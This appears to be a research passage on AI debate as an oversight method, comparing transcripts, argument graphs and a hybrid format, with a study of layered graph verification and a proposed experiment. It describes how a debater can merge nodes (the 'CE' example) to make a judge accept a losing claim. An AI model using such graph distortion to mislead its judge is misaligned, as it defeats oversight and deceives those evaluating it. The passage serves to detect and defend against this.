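Researchers studying strategic behaviour in argument graphs have mostly looked at which arguments people reveal. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) describes a game in which two players take turns adding arguments, and a player loses if their move doesn't leave the graph in a state that suits them. Players benefit from keeping their remaining arguments private. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014) mentions related work by Rahwan and Larson on agents who show or hide arguments before a judge evaluates the result. A debater who draws the graph can also change how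 the arguments connect.

For example, the defender could submit this version of the patch dispute:

```
R: "the software patch is safe to deploy"
├── A attacks R: "it alters the login check"
│   └── B attacks A: "the edit only renames a variable"
└── CE attacks R: "the payment module is untested, and it imports
    │              a file that the patch changes"
    └── D attacks CE: "the patch does not touch payments"
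```

This graph is complete, but the defender has merged C and E into one node, as if the critic had said them together. D now seems to answer both, and since nothing attacks D, the in/out rule accepts R. In the actual debate, E was the critic's reply to D, and R lost. C and E both concern the payment module, so a neutral but careless analyst could also merge them.

### A graph linked to its transcript

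A hybrid format would keep the transcript and attach every node to the passage it came from. The entry for E could look like this:

```
Node:     E attacks D
Claim:    "payments imports a file that the patch changes"
Speaker:  critic, turn 6
Passage:  "The payment module imports a file that the patch changes,
          though I haven't checked whether it uses the part that changed."
```

The judge would see each passage with a few sentences on either side and could still read the full transcript. In the patch dispute, the judge would only need to read the passage for E to see that the critic was uncertain.

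The links to the transcript also make some manipulation easy to detect. The merged node CE contains words from turns 4 and 6, but D, which supposedly answers it, comes from turn 5. A program can reject the graph by applying the rule that no statement may attack something said later. The rule wouldn't catch a defender who shortened a qualified statement or presented an evasive answer as an attack, because the turn numbers would still be in order.

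*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) proposes checking graphs in layers, starting with the method that uses the fewest resources and is most reliable. A program first looks for missing fields, duplicate labels, broken links and loops, and confirms that each node's text appears in the source. Argumentation software then evaluates the graph. An AI reviewer handles only questions that require understanding the text, such as whether a link makes sense. Cases that remain uncertain would go to another AI debate and finally to a person.

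They compared the first layer, a program, with an AI reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 112 graphs from the collection of short texts that includes the light-bulb argument. They inserted faults into copies of the graphs and ran the reviewer three times on each one. Depending on the kind of fault, the reviewer caught 96% to 100% of cases in at least one run. But it objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict on about 6% of them changed between identical runs. It objected more often to graphs with an exception, which it sometimes mistook for support. The program made none of these mistakes and took about a thousandth of a second, while the reviewer took nearly three seconds.

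The graphs had only three to ten nodes, and Bąba and Chudziak haven't yet built or tested the second layer. One of its planned checks flags any graph whose main claim ends up defeated. That result is a warning sign in a text by one author but normal when two sides disagree, so the check would need changing for debates.

Their results still support dividing the work. A program should check quotations, turn order and broken links, the opponent should look for distorted paraphrases, and the judge should settle only the disputes that could change the verdict.

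The hybrid gives the judge more to read than a graph alone, and a debater could contest harmless links to waste the judge's time. A judge might also ignore the graph and just read the transcript, in which case drawing the graph would be wasted effort.

### An experiment with three formats

Testing the hybrid would require debates in which two strong models argue over questions with known answers, before judges who can't reliably answer them on their own. Programming problems with thorough tests would work, as would difficult science questions. The debates should have several branches and leave some objections unanswered, because a single chain of replies looks much the same in every format. The correct side should speak last in half of the debates.

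Each debate would then appear as a transcript, a graph and a hybrid, all made from the same speeches. No format should include information that the others lack, such as the prior that confounded the comparison between Han and colleagues' text and graph judges. Each AI judge could see all three formats in separate sessions. People would remember the debate, so each person should see it in only one format.

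Using a formula to compute a verdict from the graphs, with base scores from the same weak judge, would take little extra work and would also show whether the computed verdict is more accurate than the judge's own.

A fourth format would help explain any improvement by using the same short claims as the graph but linking them at random. If judges did as well with it as with the graph, the benefit would come from the short claims, and nobody would need to work out how the claims connect.

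The researchers should then repeat the test with graphs that a debater has drawn to favour its own side, including merged nodes like CE. A format that helps with honest graphs could do more harm than good with dishonest ones. The hybrid will probably do better than the graph alone in this test, because the judge can compare the nodes with the speeches.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If the two formats led an AI judge to different results on 15% of debates, it would take about 470 debates to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, and about 1,300 to detect a three-point difference. With human judges who each judged one debate, detecting an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 70% would take about 350 participants per format.

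Besides accuracy, the researchers should record how often each judge accepts a wrong answer and how much time or computation each verdict takes. If the hybrid is no more accurate than the transcript but lets people reach a verdict in half the time, it could still be worth using. If it helps people but not AI judges, designers could reserve it for debates that people review.
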